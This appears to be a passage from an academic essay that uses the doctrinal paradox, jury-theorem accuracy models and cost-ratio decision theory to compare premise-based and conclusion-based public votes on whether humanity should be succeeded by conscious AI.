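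The most serious problem is that these surveys asked about a different kind of extinction. Under the Extinction premise, conscious, flourishing successors would be in place, but none of the survey questions mentioned successors. Most participants in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues assumed a catastrophe that killed everyone and involved a great deal of suffering. Their strongest reasons for calling extinction bad included the loss of all human progress and the pain of the people dying. AIs that carried on human science would weaken the first reason, and a gradual decline in births, as Shiller proposes, would remove much of the second. Participants considered painless extinction less bad than painful extinction, but on average still bad.

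An experiment by Schubert and colleagues suggests that ending humanity without killing people might not increase support for succession much. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They counted a participant as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if going from 80% to 100% seemed worse than going from no catastrophe to 80%. In a British sample, only 23% of those who answered found extinction uniquely bad. When the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, the figure was 47%. In a US sample, it rose only from 19% to 29%, which could have been due to chance. When fewer people die, participants may pay more attention to the end of humanity itself.

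The biggest change came when the researchers told participants that humanity would have a very long and happy future if it survived. In that case, 77% of the British sample and 67% of the US sample found extinction uniquely bad. This is awkward for supporters of succession, because technology good enough to produce flourishing AIs might also give humans a wonderful future, and people seem to mind extinction most when such a future is at stake.

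In another part of the study, participants who expected a better future also tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51. If people who are optimistic about humanity's future are also optimistic about AI lives, they would tend to accept the Flourishing premise and reject the Extinction premise, while pessimists would do the opposite. The example electorate has two blocs much like these. But Schubert and colleagues asked only about humanity's future, so the link to optimism about AI lives is a guess.

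### Both procedures would probably refuse today

If most people think human extinction is bad enough to rule out succession, the Extinction premise fails and both procedures produce a decision against succession. That is the most likely result today, whatever people think about consciousness and flourishing.

Recent polls on AI and human survival point the same way, although they measure worry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, which indicates that they do not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. However, someone who is not worried about AI does not necessarily want it to take over. They may be certain that AI could never end humanity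 but still think that such an ending would be terrible.

Support for banning sentient AI is relevant to a direct vote on succession, since people who don't want anyone to build conscious machines would presumably not want those machines to replace us, but that support varies widely between surveys. In the Ipsos sample described by Pauketat and colleagues, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 31% of the public agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience, while 41% disagreed. The difference between the samples cannot explain all of this gap, because 57% of the AIMS respondents on Prolific also supported a ban. The wording of the question apparently matters a great deal, and it would also matter in a ballot on succession.

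None of these surveys of consciousness and extinction put all three premises to the same people, so the share who accept all three is unknown. Researchers could estimate it fairly cheaply, to within about three percentage points, by asking 1,000 randomly chosen people about each premise and then about succession.

### What change of opinion would make the procedures diverge?

If the other two premises already had majorities, the two procedures would give different results only if the Extinction premise also won a majority while succession itself still lacked one. An electorate that gradually came to support succession would probably pass through this stage, because the premise-based procedure approves succession as soon as the least popular premise passes 50%. The conclusion-based procedure would still reject it at that point, unless almost everyone who accepted that premise also accepted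 the other two.

The following table keeps support for the Consciousness and Flourishing premises at 90% and 60%, as in the example electorate, and assumes that opinions on the three premises are statistically independent.

| Accept the Extinction premise | Accept all three | Premise-based result | Conclusion-based result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 18% | refuse | refuse |
| 52% | 28% | approve | refuse |
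| 80% | 43% | approve | refuse |
| 95% | 51% | approve | approve |

Under these assumptions, the premise-based result changes when support for the Extinction premise passes 50%, but the conclusion-based result changes only when that support passes about 93%. The two procedures would disagree between those two levels.

The size of that range depends on why people change their minds. Some might come to accept extinction because they became convinced that the successors would be conscious and live wonderfully. They would then accept all three premises, and support for succession would rise along with support for the Extinction premise. Others might decide that the world would be better off without humans, while still believing that machines feel nothing. They would help the Extinction premise pass but vote against succession, making divergence more likely.

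The wording of the Extinction premise could have the same effect without anyone changing their mind. The premise concerns extinction "with such successors in place". Voters who are sure that no machine could ever be conscious can agree that extinction would be tolerable if conscious, flourishing successors took over, because in their view that will never happen. They would say yes to the Extinction premise and no to succession. The public may therefore be closer to divergence than polls on extinction suggest, and the refusal of succession is less secure under the premise-based procedure than under the conclusion-based one.

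Opinions about AI can move by more than the 16 points the Extinction premise would need. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of American liberals were concerned in 2026 that AI could end humanity, up from 42% in 2023. This 19-point rise presumably works against succession, though. The share of conservatives who were concerned hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%.

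### Do large electorates vote like this?

One suggestive case is a 1990 referendum in which Californians voted on three related environmental measures. Majorities accepted two and rejected the third, but List reports that fewer than 6% of the voters sampled by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker (1997) had chosen that combination.

That figure is surprisingly low, because if votes on the three measures had been statistically independent, bare majorities on each would have put at least 12.5% of voters behind the winning combination. Unless many people skipped a measure, the votes were therefore not independent. Perhaps most voters treated the measures as a package. For example, if 43% vote yes on everything, 43% vote no on everything, 5% accept only the first two measures, 4.5% accept only the first and 4.5% accept only the second, then the first two measures pass with 52.5% each and the third fails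 with 43%, although only 5% of voters chose that combination.

The California vote does not show that succession would split opinion in the same way. The measures were not premises for a further decision, and there was no separate vote on the winning combination. List says only that the case would be a straightforward example of the paradox if that combination had served as the premises for some conclusion, or if it had faced a separate vote and lost. Package voting would also affect succession differently, because the combination that leads to approval is yes on all three premises, which is how a bloc of enthusiasts would vote. If nearly everyone voted yes on everything or no on everything, the two procedures would usually agree.

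A mathematical result helps to explain what happens as an electorate grows. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, give each voter a set of probabilities for the possible combinations of answers. The probabilities can differ from voter to voter, but every combination must have some chance, and the random part of each voter's answers must be independent of everyone else's. Liu and Xia then imagine an adversary who chooses each voter's probabilities from a fixed set so as to make the paradox as likely as possible. As the number of voters, n, increases, the likelihood of the paradox behaves in one of four ways:

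- It is zero if no possible set of votes could produce the paradox, as when there is only one voter.
- It falls exponentially if every average of opinion the adversary can produce is safely away from a conflict.
- It falls in proportion to 1/√n if the conclusion depends on a single premise and the two votes have matching thresholds, so that only ties can cause trouble.
- Otherwise it stays above some fixed level, however many people vote.

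The result holds for any number of premises and any rule connecting them to the conclusion. The third case cannot arise under the basic rule for succession, because the conclusion depends on three premises. As the electorate grows, the probability that the two voting methods give different results therefore either falls exponentially or does not disappear, depending on average opinion.

If each voter had a 45% chance of accepting the Extinction premise, the premise would still pass about 16% of the time with 101 voters, and the two procedures could then diverge. With 1,001 voters, it would pass less than 0.1% of the time. If average opinion instead resembled the example electorate, adding voters would make divergence almost certain, as List had already shown for voters who all share the same probabilities. If all eight combinations of answers were equally likely, the chance of divergence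 would approach one in eight as voters were added, since each premise would pass half of the time and support for succession would stay close to 12.5%.

Chance would therefore matter very little in a national vote unless opinion on a premise, or on succession itself, were almost evenly divided. An event that changed millions of minds at once would matter much more, because it would shift average opinion and could move the electorate from one case to another.

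## Which procedure is more often right when voters answer sincerely?

Polls can suggest whether the two procedures would disagree about succession, but not which one would be right. That depends on how well voters judge the premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz compared the procedures using a model in which voters report their real judgments and are right more than half the time. In a large electorate of such voters, the premise-based procedure is far more accurate. A small committee of weak judges does slightly better with the conclusion-based procedure, mainly because it leads to refusal more often.

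### The model

Bovens and Rabinowicz worked with two premises. With the three premises for succession, the model has these parts:

- n is the number of voters. It is odd, so there are no ties.
- p is each voter's competence, as in the jury theorem. It is above one half, and it is the same for every premise, whether the premise is true or false.
- q is the probability, before anyone votes, that a given premise is true. The premises are independent of each other, so succession is right with probability q³.
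- M is the probability that a majority judges a given premise correctly.

Mistakes are also independent, both between voters and between one voter's answers to different questions.

M is the sum, over every k above n/2, of the probability that exactly k voters judge a premise correctly. That probability is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. This calculation gave the earlier figures of about 65% for three voters and 98% for 101 when p was 0.6.

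The value q is the prior probability that each premise is true, and it does not depend on the voters. If q is 0.5, succession is right in one case out of eight.

### Right for the right reasons

A group that votes on premises is right for the right reasons when the majority judges all three premises correctly. Since the three majorities are independent in the model, this happens with probability M³.

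A group that votes only on succession makes no collective judgment about the premises, so Bovens and Rabinowicz count it as right for the right reasons when more than half of its members each judge every premise correctly. A single voter does this with probability p³, so replacing p with p³ in the formula for M gives the probability that the group meets this standard.

| Competence | Voters | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
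|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 27% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 43% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 101 | 94% | almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 92% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 11 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 101 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The premise-based procedure can never do worse by this standard. If more than half of the voters are right about all three premises, then a majority is right about each of consciousness, flourishing and extinction. So whenever the conclusion-based procedure is right for the right reasons, the premise-based procedure is too.

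Each premise can get a correct majority even when most voters are wrong about at least one premise. For example, if each of three voters is wrong about a different premise, every premise still gets at least two correct votes out of three. Such cases can occur whenever voters are fallible and their mistakes on different premises are at least partly independent. That is why Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, call the premise-based procedure universally superior at reaching the truth for the right reasons.

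The standard is somewhat generous to the premise-based procedure, though. Suppose all three premises are true in the case just described. The group approves succession and counts as right for the right reasons, even though every voter has made a mistake and thinks succession is wrong. A majority accepts each premise, but no voter accepts all three.

### Right for any reason

A group can also correctly refuse succession for mistaken reasons. Suppose the successors would be conscious and extinction would be tolerable, but the successors would not flourish, so the right decision is to refuse. If the majority wrongly believes that the successors would flourish but would not be conscious, the second error offsets the first and the group still refuses.

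Only refusals can be right by luck in this way. A group approves only if it accepts every premise, and approval is correct only if every premise is true, so a group that approves correctly has judged every premise correctly.

The conclusion-based procedure approves succession only when the premise-based one does too, so List splits the comparison into two cases. If all the premises are true, approval is right, and the premise-based procedure is at least as accurate. If any premise is false, refusal is right, and the conclusion-based procedure is at least as accurate. Both results hold for any number of voters and any level of competence.

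The figures below are for three voters with p = 0.6. When j of the three premises are false, each of the three wins a majority with probability M³⁻ʲ(1 − M)ʲ. A single voter accepts all three with probability p³⁻ʲ(1 − p)ʲ, and the conclusion-based procedure approves if at least two of the three voters accept them all.

| False premises | Premise-based procedure is right | Conclusion-based procedure is right |
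|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 12% |
| One | 85% | 94% |
| Two | 92% | 97% |
| Three | 96% | 99% |

Overall accuracy is the average of these rows, weighted by their probabilities. With q = 0.5, the weights are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so the premise-based procedure is right 82% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 86%.

Bovens and Rabinowicz found that the conclusion-based procedure tends to be right more often when there are few voters, when p is low and when q is low. Small groups of weak judges make many mistakes, and a false premise can easily pass by two votes to one. The conclusion-based procedure wrongly accepts the conclusion only if at least two of the three voters each accept a false premise along with all the others, which is much less likely. A low q helps this procedure because refusal is then the right answer more often. If q falls to 0.2, the three voters are right 93%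 of the time with the premise-based procedure and 97% with the conclusion-based one. If q rises to 0.8, they are right 56% of the time with the premise-based procedure and 53% with the conclusion-based one.

An earlier calculation made the conclusion-based procedure look better than it is. In an appendix to Pettit's 2001 article, Pettit and Rabinowicz calculated that with three voters, two premises and a competence of two thirds, the premise-based procedure would be right 77% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 81%. But they averaged a voter's accuracy over the four possible combinations of true and false premises before working out how often a majority would be right.

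The order matters because all voters face the same situation, so when both premises are true, they all find the question hard at once. Calculating the majority's accuracy in each situation first, as Bovens and Rabinowicz later did, gives 78%. The conclusion-based procedure still leads in this example, but only by about one percentage point.

### Why large electorates favour voting on the premises

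In a large electorate, the share of voters who give an answer is close to the probability that any one voter gives it. Suppose all three premises are true and each voter judges each premise independently, with a probability p of 0.6 of being right. About 60% of voters accept each premise, but only 0.6³, or about 22%, accept all three. The premise-based procedure therefore correctly approves succession, while the conclusion-based procedure wrongly rejects it. Adding more voters makes both results more certain.

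List proved that, for any number of premises, if all of them are true, a large electorate voting directly on succession will approve it only if a typical voter is more likely than not to accept every premise. If a voter accepts each premise independently with probability p, then with three premises p³ must be above one half, so p must be above about 0.794. The threshold is about 0.707 for two premises and 0.891 for six.

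If competence lies between one half and the threshold and all the premises are true, the probability that the two procedures give different results approaches one as the electorate grows. If any premise is false, that probability approaches zero, because a majority will reject the false premise and both procedures will lead to refusal. List adds that the conclusion-based procedure reaches this correct refusal more reliably with any given number of voters, so the premise-based procedure needs more voters to be as reliable.

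Voters can judge the premises fairly well and still fall below the 79% threshold. If succession is right and each of 101 voters has a 75% chance of judging any given premise correctly, a direct vote would approve succession only about 6% of the time, while a vote on the premises would approve it almost every time. It is hard to know how competent real voters would be, but 79% accuracy seems a lot to ask on a question such as whether an unfamiliar machine is conscious.

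At the other end of the range, the premise-based procedure is less reliable, because all of its good results require p to be above one half on every premise. Suppose 101 voters have a competence of 0.6 on flourishing and extinction but only 0.4 on consciousness, perhaps because machines that talk about their feelings are convincing whether or not they have any. A majority will then usually be wrong about consciousness.

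If the successors would not be conscious but the other two premises are true, the electorate approves succession 94% of the time. Voters might never find out that the successors are not conscious, since this is hard to check afterwards. With q = 0.5, the premise-based procedure's accuracy falls to about 76%, while the conclusion-based procedure's stays at 87.5%.

### Does either procedure beat always refusing?

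With 101 voters, p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the conclusion-based procedure is right 87.5% of the time. It is right this often because succession is wrong in 87.5% of cases and the electorate practically never approves it, whatever the truth is. Always refusing succession, without holding a vote, would be right just as often.

| Voters | Premise-based procedure is right | Conclusion-based procedure is right | Always refusing is right |
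|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.8% | 85.8% | 87.5% |
| 11 | 85.7% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| 17 | 87.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 101 | 98.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

With three voters, both procedures are right less often than always refusing, and no other way of counting the votes could beat always refusing. Suppose all three voters accept all three premises. Three votes in favour raise the probability of each premise from 50% to 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³), or 77%. The probability that all three premises are true is then 0.77³, or about 46%, so refusing is more likely to be right even when the vote for succession is unanimous.

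With q = 0.5, the premise-based procedure beats always refusing when M³ is above one half, which requires M to be above 0.794. This is List's threshold, applied to the majority instead of the individual voter. A single voter with a competence of 0.6 falls below it, but a majority vote among 17 such voters exceeds it. The conclusion-based procedure cannot benefit from the group in this way, because each voter has to combine the three judgments before other people's votes can correct any mistakes in them.

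According to List, accuracy should not be measured with one overall percentage. A medical test that always comes back negative will be right almost every time if the disease is rare, but it is useless for finding out who is ill. List therefore separates the probability of accepting a true claim from the probability of rejecting a false one. In a direct vote, the 101 voters almost never approve succession, whether it is right or wrong, so they do very badly on the first measure and very well on the second.

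This objection is convincing for the large electorate, but less convincing as a reason to ignore the overall percentage altogether, because anyone choosing a procedure for a single decision will care how likely that decision is to be wrong. They can estimate this from the percentage if they have some idea of q. On succession, however, people may disagree about q as much as about the premises. Someone who sets q at 0.8 will think that always refusing is right only 49% of the time, and that 101 voters judging the premises would be right 96% of the time.

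One way to avoid relying on q is to compare how often a group accepts the conclusion when it is false with how often it rejects the conclusion when it is true. *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) does this for two premises. If both error rates count equally, the premise-based procedure is best for every odd number of voters from three up and every level of competence between one half and one.

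This is consistent with Bovens and Rabinowicz. When q is low, succession is rarely right, so wrongly refusing it only slightly lowers the overall percentage of right decisions. Alabert and Farré's measure gives that error full weight no matter how rarely it can happen.

With three voters, three premises and p = 0.6, the premise-based procedure refuses a right succession 73% of the time and approves one with a single false premise 15% of the time. For the conclusion-based procedure, these rates are 88% and 6%. The two error rates add up to 88% for the premise-based procedure and 94% for the conclusion-based one. Always refusing gives a total of 100%, so by this measure both procedures do better, even with three weak voters. The result changes if one kind of error matters more than the other, as it surely does for succession.

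### What the simulations add

Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, calculated how accuracy changes with group size. Their example is a city council that should approve a new harbour only if there is enough demand for it and it would not badly affect a nearby marine reserve. They set q at 0.5 and tried competences of 0.56, 0.64, 0.72 and 0.8, with councils of up to about 40 members.

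At a competence of 0.56, the premise-based procedure did worse in small councils, because majorities too often accepted a false premise by chance. At 0.64 it generally did better, and at 0.8 the two procedures differed little. Below the threshold of 0.707, the accuracy of the conclusion-based procedure approached 75% as the council grew. With two premises, a council that always refused would also be right 75% of the time, so the pattern is the same as for succession.

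Hartmann and colleagues also compared the premise-based procedure with the best possible decision. They imagined an outsider, such as a mayor, who sees every councillor's judgments, knows p and q, and makes that decision using the laws of probability. With 11 councillors and q = 0.7, the procedure came very close to this ideal for typical levels of competence, so the mayor's calculation would improve little on a simple count. This is not always true, because with the three voters on succession the ideal decision is to ignore their judgments and refuse.

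A real mayor would have to guess how competent the councillors are. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that it is safer to guess too high than too low, because a mayor who trusts the council too much follows its majorities on the premises, while one who trusts it too little ignores good advice. But when the councillors are weak, following them can be less accurate than always refusing. Eleven councillors with a competence of 0.55 would be right about 70% of the time using the premise-based procedure, while always refusing would be right 75% of the time. For a question as new as succession, it is not obvious that overestimating the voters is safer than underestimating them.

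### What does a disagreement reveal?

Suppose the electorate votes on the premises and on succession itself, and each premise wins a majority but succession does not. The model gives a probability that succession is nevertheless right.

With 101 voters, p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, each premise is as likely to pass as to fail, so all three pass in 12.5% of votes. The direct vote almost never succeeds, so the procedures diverge in nearly all of these cases. Succession is right and the procedures diverge in 12.5% × 0.939, or 11.7%, of all votes. When the procedures diverge, the probability that succession is right is therefore about 11.7/12.5, or 0.94.

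With three voters, the procedures diverge in 7.8% of all votes. Succession is right in about 24% of those cases, or 1.9% of all votes. That is roughly double the 12.5% chance before the vote, but refusal is still more likely to be right.

These probabilities also determine which procedure is more accurate overall, because exactly one procedure is right whenever the two diverge. The premise-based procedure is more accurate if the probability that succession is right, given a divergence, is above 0.5, and the conclusion-based procedure is more accurate if it is below 0.5. This probability is 0.42 with 11 voters and 0.51 with 17, the point at which the premise-based procedure becomes more accurate.

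All of these numbers apply when people know only that the procedures disagreed. If people also know the vote totals, the probabilities depend heavily on the margins. Suppose each premise passed by 51 votes to 50. A one-vote margin provides only as much evidence as a single voter's opinion, so each premise is 60% likely to be true and succession is right with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. If each premise passed by 61 to 40, the probability would be above 99.9%.

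In this model, once the three totals are known, the direct vote gives no further information about whether succession is right. A voter's answer about consciousness doesn't indicate whether their answer about extinction is correct, so it doesn't matter which voters hold which combination of views. With the same three totals, support for succession could be 5% or 45% without changing the probability that succession is right.

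This is the model's strongest support for the premise-based procedure, but also a reason to be careful with it. In a national vote, the same formula would turn a majority of a few hundred votes on each premise into near certainty about whether machines are conscious and whether humanity should end. That certainty would be unjustified, because the formula treats every voter as an independent source of evidence, and millions of people who have read the same articles and talked to the same machines are far from independent.

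### When people judge the conclusion better than the premises

The model assumes that voters form opinions on the premises and work out the conclusion from them. List describes the opposite situation, in which people can tell that something is wrong but not what it is. In the example, a committee has to decide whether a space shuttle is safe, which it is only if every component works. If one is faulty, each expert may have a better than even chance of noticing a problem but a less than even chance of identifying the faulty part.

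Suppose one of the three premises is false and each voter has a 60% chance of sensing that succession would be a mistake. If these voters are equally likely to reject the Consciousness, Flourishing or Extinction premise, about 20% of the electorate rejects each one. Every premise then passes with about 80% support, and premise-based voting wrongly approves succession. In a direct vote, about 60% are against, and an electorate of 101 voters correctly refuses 98% of the time. If all three premises are true and each voter has a 60% chance of accepting them all, the direct vote correctly approves succession, also 98% of the time.

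List concludes that a group should vote on whichever claims its members judge better than chance. The premise-based procedure is more accurate if they can judge only the premises, and the conclusion-based procedure is more accurate if they can judge only the conclusion.

Kornhauser and Sager point out that people are often surer of a political outcome than of the reasons for it, but this confidence doesn't show that a direct vote on succession is more likely to be right. Engineers have reason to trust a vague sense that a shuttle is unsafe, because they have worked on other shuttles and learned which worries were justified. No voter has seen a succession, so voters have had no chance to test their feelings about it in this way. A strong feeling that humanity should not end could reflect something the three premises leave out, or it could be the bias that Shiller thinks it is, and we can't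 tell which from voters' accuracy on past decisions.

The premises have the same problem, because people have no record of correct judgments about machine consciousness either. But people can test their opinions on consciousness and flourishing against arguments and experiments, which gives them some chance of improving. So List's exception doesn't clearly apply to succession, although no good evidence rules it out.

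### Do the reasons matter if the decision is right?

Pettit argues that people are free only if they can contest what their government does, and that they can do this only if the government has given its reasons and will change course when those reasons turn out to be bad. Voting on premises puts a group's reasons on record, which gives its critics something definite to argue with that a vote on the conclusion alone would not.

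Pettit adds that the result of a direct vote depends both on how many people accept each premise and on how far those groups overlap, and that the overlap is an accident, not a reason for or against anything. In the model, too, the overlap carries no information about the truth.

Another argument for premise-based voting is practical. Voters who decide only on the conclusion can more easily hide a prejudice, and they can stop thinking as soon as they reject one premise. Someone who is certain that extinction would be intolerable can vote against succession without considering whether the successors would be conscious, but would have to answer that question on a premise ballot.

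According to List, the legal scholar Bruce Chapman (2002), in *Rational Aggregation*, also favours the premise-based procedure because it makes a group's reasons public.

Pettit and Rabinowicz's calculation seemed to show that the conclusion-based procedure was more accurate overall. Pettit replied that a group that reaches the truth through bad reasons is lucky and does not know the truth. He argued that public deliberation is meant to help people understand what they are deciding, so the right test is how often the group is right for the right reasons. The premise-based procedure always does at least as well on that test as the conclusion-based one.

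Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that this relies on a reliabilist idea of knowledge, in which a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a reliable method, whether or not the believer can give good reasons for it. On this view, a group that used an accurate voting procedure could know that succession is wrong even if its members were confused about why. Where the conclusion-based procedure is more accurate, it would also be the better source of knowledge.

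The reliabilist reply gives little support to the conclusion-based procedure here. In a large electorate with a competence of 0.6, the premise-based procedure is also more reliable, so it does better on both ideas of knowledge. In the committee of three, the conclusion-based procedure is more accurate than the premise-based one, but less accurate than always refusing. Always refusing ignores the evidence, so a procedure that does worse is a poor candidate for producing knowledge. The reply is stronger in cases like the space shuttle, where people can detect a problem that they cannot locate.

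Pettit's argument from public reasons fits a court, a committee or perhaps a parliament, but it was never meant for a referendum. Pettit accepts that a large electorate will rarely agree on which considerations should settle a question, and sees nothing to gain from making it reason collectively in this way. The premise-based procedure has its greatest advantage in accuracy when there are many voters, which is where Pettit's argument is weakest.

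For succession, the dispute concerns only refusals, because an approval can't be correct unless all three premises are true and the group's reasons are right. A correct refusal made for the wrong reasons would still keep humanity in existence, so many voters may not care about the reasons. But the reasons could matter later. An electorate that correctly refused succession because of extinction, but wrongly declared that the AI would not be conscious, might then treat conscious machines as tools.

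## Does the answer change when a wrong yes cannot be undone?

Bovens and Rabinowicz compared the procedures by how often they are right, which treats every mistake as equally bad. That is hard to accept for succession, because an electorate that wrongly approves it will no longer exist to reverse the decision. After a wrong refusal, the electorate can vote again in twenty years, perhaps knowing more about machine minds, and will have lost only that time.

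Hartmann and colleagues noticed the same difference in their harbour example. A council that wrongly builds the harbour has to live with the consequences, while a council that refuses can still correct its judgment later. The difference is greater for extinction, which can't be reversed at all, whereas a town could at least close a bad harbour.

The cost ratio, L, is how many times worse wrongful approval is than wrongful refusal. It could be very large. Suppose a rightful succession would bring benefits spread evenly over a million years, and a wrongful one would do as much harm as a rightful one does good. Wrongly refusing for twenty years would then lose one part in 50,000 of those benefits, so L would be 50,000.

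But a refusal can also be final, because humanity might die in an unrelated catastrophe before the next vote and leave no successors. Some approvals are less final than they sound. The replacement Shiller describes would take generations of falling births, so people could stop halfway, and if a few human communities remained, they could grow again. L therefore depends on the exact proposal being voted on.

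How bad a wrong yes is also depends on which premise is false. If the successors are not conscious, nobody is left to experience anything or to discover the mistake. If they are conscious but miserable, the result may be worse than an empty world. If they flourish and the mistake was only about how bad it is to lose humanity, many good lives still follow. L is the average over these cases. If the first two were each 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the last only twice as bad, and all three equally likely, L would be about 67.

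This does not count the badness of extinction twice, because the Extinction premise concerns a future in which good successors exist, while L also covers futures in which they don't.

### How sure does an electorate have to be?

Let P be the probability that succession is right, given everything the electorate knows, and let a wrongful refusal cost 1 unit. Approving has an expected cost of (1 − P) × L, because approval is a mistake with probability 1 − P. Refusing has an expected cost of P. Approving is better only if P is greater than (1 − P) × L, which rearranges to:

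P > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, a yes requires a probability above 50% that it is right. If a wrong yes is 9 times as bad, the probability must be above 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 99%. At 50,000 times as bad, the chance of being wrong must be below about 1 in 50,000. Under this standard rule of decision theory, the odds in favour of yes must exceed the ratio of the two losses. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves the rule in this form for deciding whether evidence supports or refutes a scientific claim.

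Succession requires all three premises to be true, so each has to be more certain than the conclusion. If the premises are independent and equally likely, and a wrong yes is L times as bad as a wrong no, each premise needs a probability above the cube root of L / (1 + L). That threshold is 79% when L is 1, 96.5% when L is 9 and 99.7% when L is 99.

### A test with a mild penalty

Hartmann and colleagues checked whether irreversibility would overturn their support for voting on premises. They used two premises and 11 voters, with p and q both set at 0.7. They scored a correct decision as 1 and a wrongful refusal as 0, and tried both −0.5 and −1 for a wrongful approval.

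They tested a continuous family of voting rules, from the premise-based procedure to the conclusion-based procedure, with rules in between that give some weight to voters' opinions on the conclusion. With both penalties, the expected payoff fell steadily as that weight increased. They concluded that there is no need to give those opinions much weight, even when wrongful approval is penalized significantly more heavily than wrongful refusal.

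The penalties were mild, though. Compared with the correct decision, a wrongful refusal lost 1 unit and a wrongful approval lost 1.5 or 2. Those ratios may suit a decision about a harbour, but hardly anyone would say that wrongly ending humanity is only twice as bad as wrongly keeping it for a while.

In the same set-up, the conclusion-based procedure does better once L passes about 7.5. This is because the premise-based procedure raises the chance of a rightful approval by 18.5 percentage points and the chance of a wrongful one by 2.5 points, and 18.5 divided by 2.5 is roughly 7.5. Hartmann and colleagues' result is correct for the ratios they tried, but not for those that matter for succession.

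### Counting the two errors separately

Alabert and Farré's comparison favoured the premise-based procedure when both error rates counted equally, but their method, borrowed from signal detection and medical testing, also allows unequal weights. They gave the rate of wrongful approval a weight w and the rate of wrongful refusal a weight 1 − w, and looked for the procedure with the lowest weighted total. Approval is wrong when one or both of their two premises are false. They used the case with one false premise because it produces the most wrongful approvals.

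The premise-based procedure is still better if wrongful approval gets less weight than wrongful refusal. If wrongful approval gets more weight, which procedure is better depends on the voters. The table uses Alabert and Farré's figures for 11 voters and converts their critical weights into ratios.

| Competence | Wrongful approval: premise-based | Wrongful approval: conclusion-based | Wrongful refusal: premise-based | Wrongful refusal: conclusion-based | Weight ratio at which conclusion-based overtakes |
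|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 18.6% | 2.8% | 43.2% | 83.4% | 2.6 |
| 0.75 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 6.8% | 33.5% | 10.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.9% | 64 |

Competent voters make the premise-based procedure safe enough for fairly high stakes. With weak voters, it loses its lead almost at once.

The weights apply to error rates, so they equal how many times worse a wrong yes is than a wrong no only if succession is as likely to be right as wrong. With two premises that are each true half the time, a yes would be wrong in three cases out of four, so there are more chances to make that error. The figure of 2.6 for the weakest voters then corresponds to a wrong yes being only about 1.1 times as bad as a wrong no.

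Alabert and Farré also considered a compromise called the path-based rule. It approves if the people who accept both premises outnumber those who reject the first and also outnumber those who reject the second. With 11 voters and a competence of 0.6, this rule is the best of the three for weight ratios between about 2.3 and 4.6, and the conclusion-based procedure is best above that. If the path-based rule were extended to three premises, it would reject succession in the example electorate, because the 30% who accept all three are fewer than the 40% who reject the Flourishing premise.

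In a follow-up, *Optimal Decision Rules for the Discursive Dilemma*, Alabert, Farré and Montes (2023) compare the premise-based procedure with every rule that treats the two premises alike and never turns an approval into a refusal because a voter switched to yes. They prove that the premise-based procedure is the best of these rules only if the weight ratio is no higher than p / (1 − p), the odds that a single voter is right. This limit is 1.5 for a competence of 0.6 and 9 for 0.9, and adding voters does not raise it.

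The reason is that both premises can pass by a single vote, and a one-vote margin is only as much evidence as one voter's opinion. The premise-based procedure then approves on too little evidence if wrongful approval is much worse than wrongful refusal. There is also a lower limit, because when wrongful approval is less bad than wrongful refusal, a group should sometimes approve even though a premise narrowly failed. With 11 voters and a competence of 0.6, the premise-based procedure is the best available rule only for weight ratios between about 1.3 and 1.5.

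According to Alabert and colleagues, the conclusion-based procedure is never the best rule, although it can beat the premise-based one. Suppose there are three voters and two premises. If two voters accept both premises and the third rejects both, a direct vote on the conclusion approves it. If one voter accepts both premises and the other two each accept a different one, a direct vote rejects it. In both cases each premise gets two votes out of three, which counts as the same evidence in this model, so the best rule would treat the two cases alike.

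Alabert and colleagues add that a group should refuse even after a unanimous vote in favour if its voters are unreliable and a wrong yes would be bad enough. For succession, if p = 0.6, q = 0.5 and a wrong yes is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong no, a group of 19 voters should refuse even if they all accept all three premises. The odds that succession is right would be about 740 to 1, below the 1,000 to 1 needed to justify a yes.

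### Break-even points for a large electorate

In the earlier example of 101 voters, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the premise-based procedure wrongly approves succession in about 0.77% of votes and wrongly refuses it in another 0.77%. The conclusion-based procedure practically never approves succession, and it wrongly refuses it in 12.5% of votes. If a wrongful approval is L times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the expected losses per hundred votes, measured in wrongful refusals, are 0.77 × (1 + L) for the premise-based procedure and 12.5 for the conclusion-based one. The premise-based procedure has the lower expected loss until L reaches about 15.

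Above that ratio the conclusion-based procedure is better, but only because refusing every time is the cheaper policy at those stakes.

| Voters | Cost ratio above which the conclusion-based procedure is better |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 |
| 11 | 0.7 |
| 17 | 1.05 |
| 101 | 15 |
| 201 | 160 |
| 301 | 1,500 |
| 501 | 110,000 |
| 1,001 | 4 billion |

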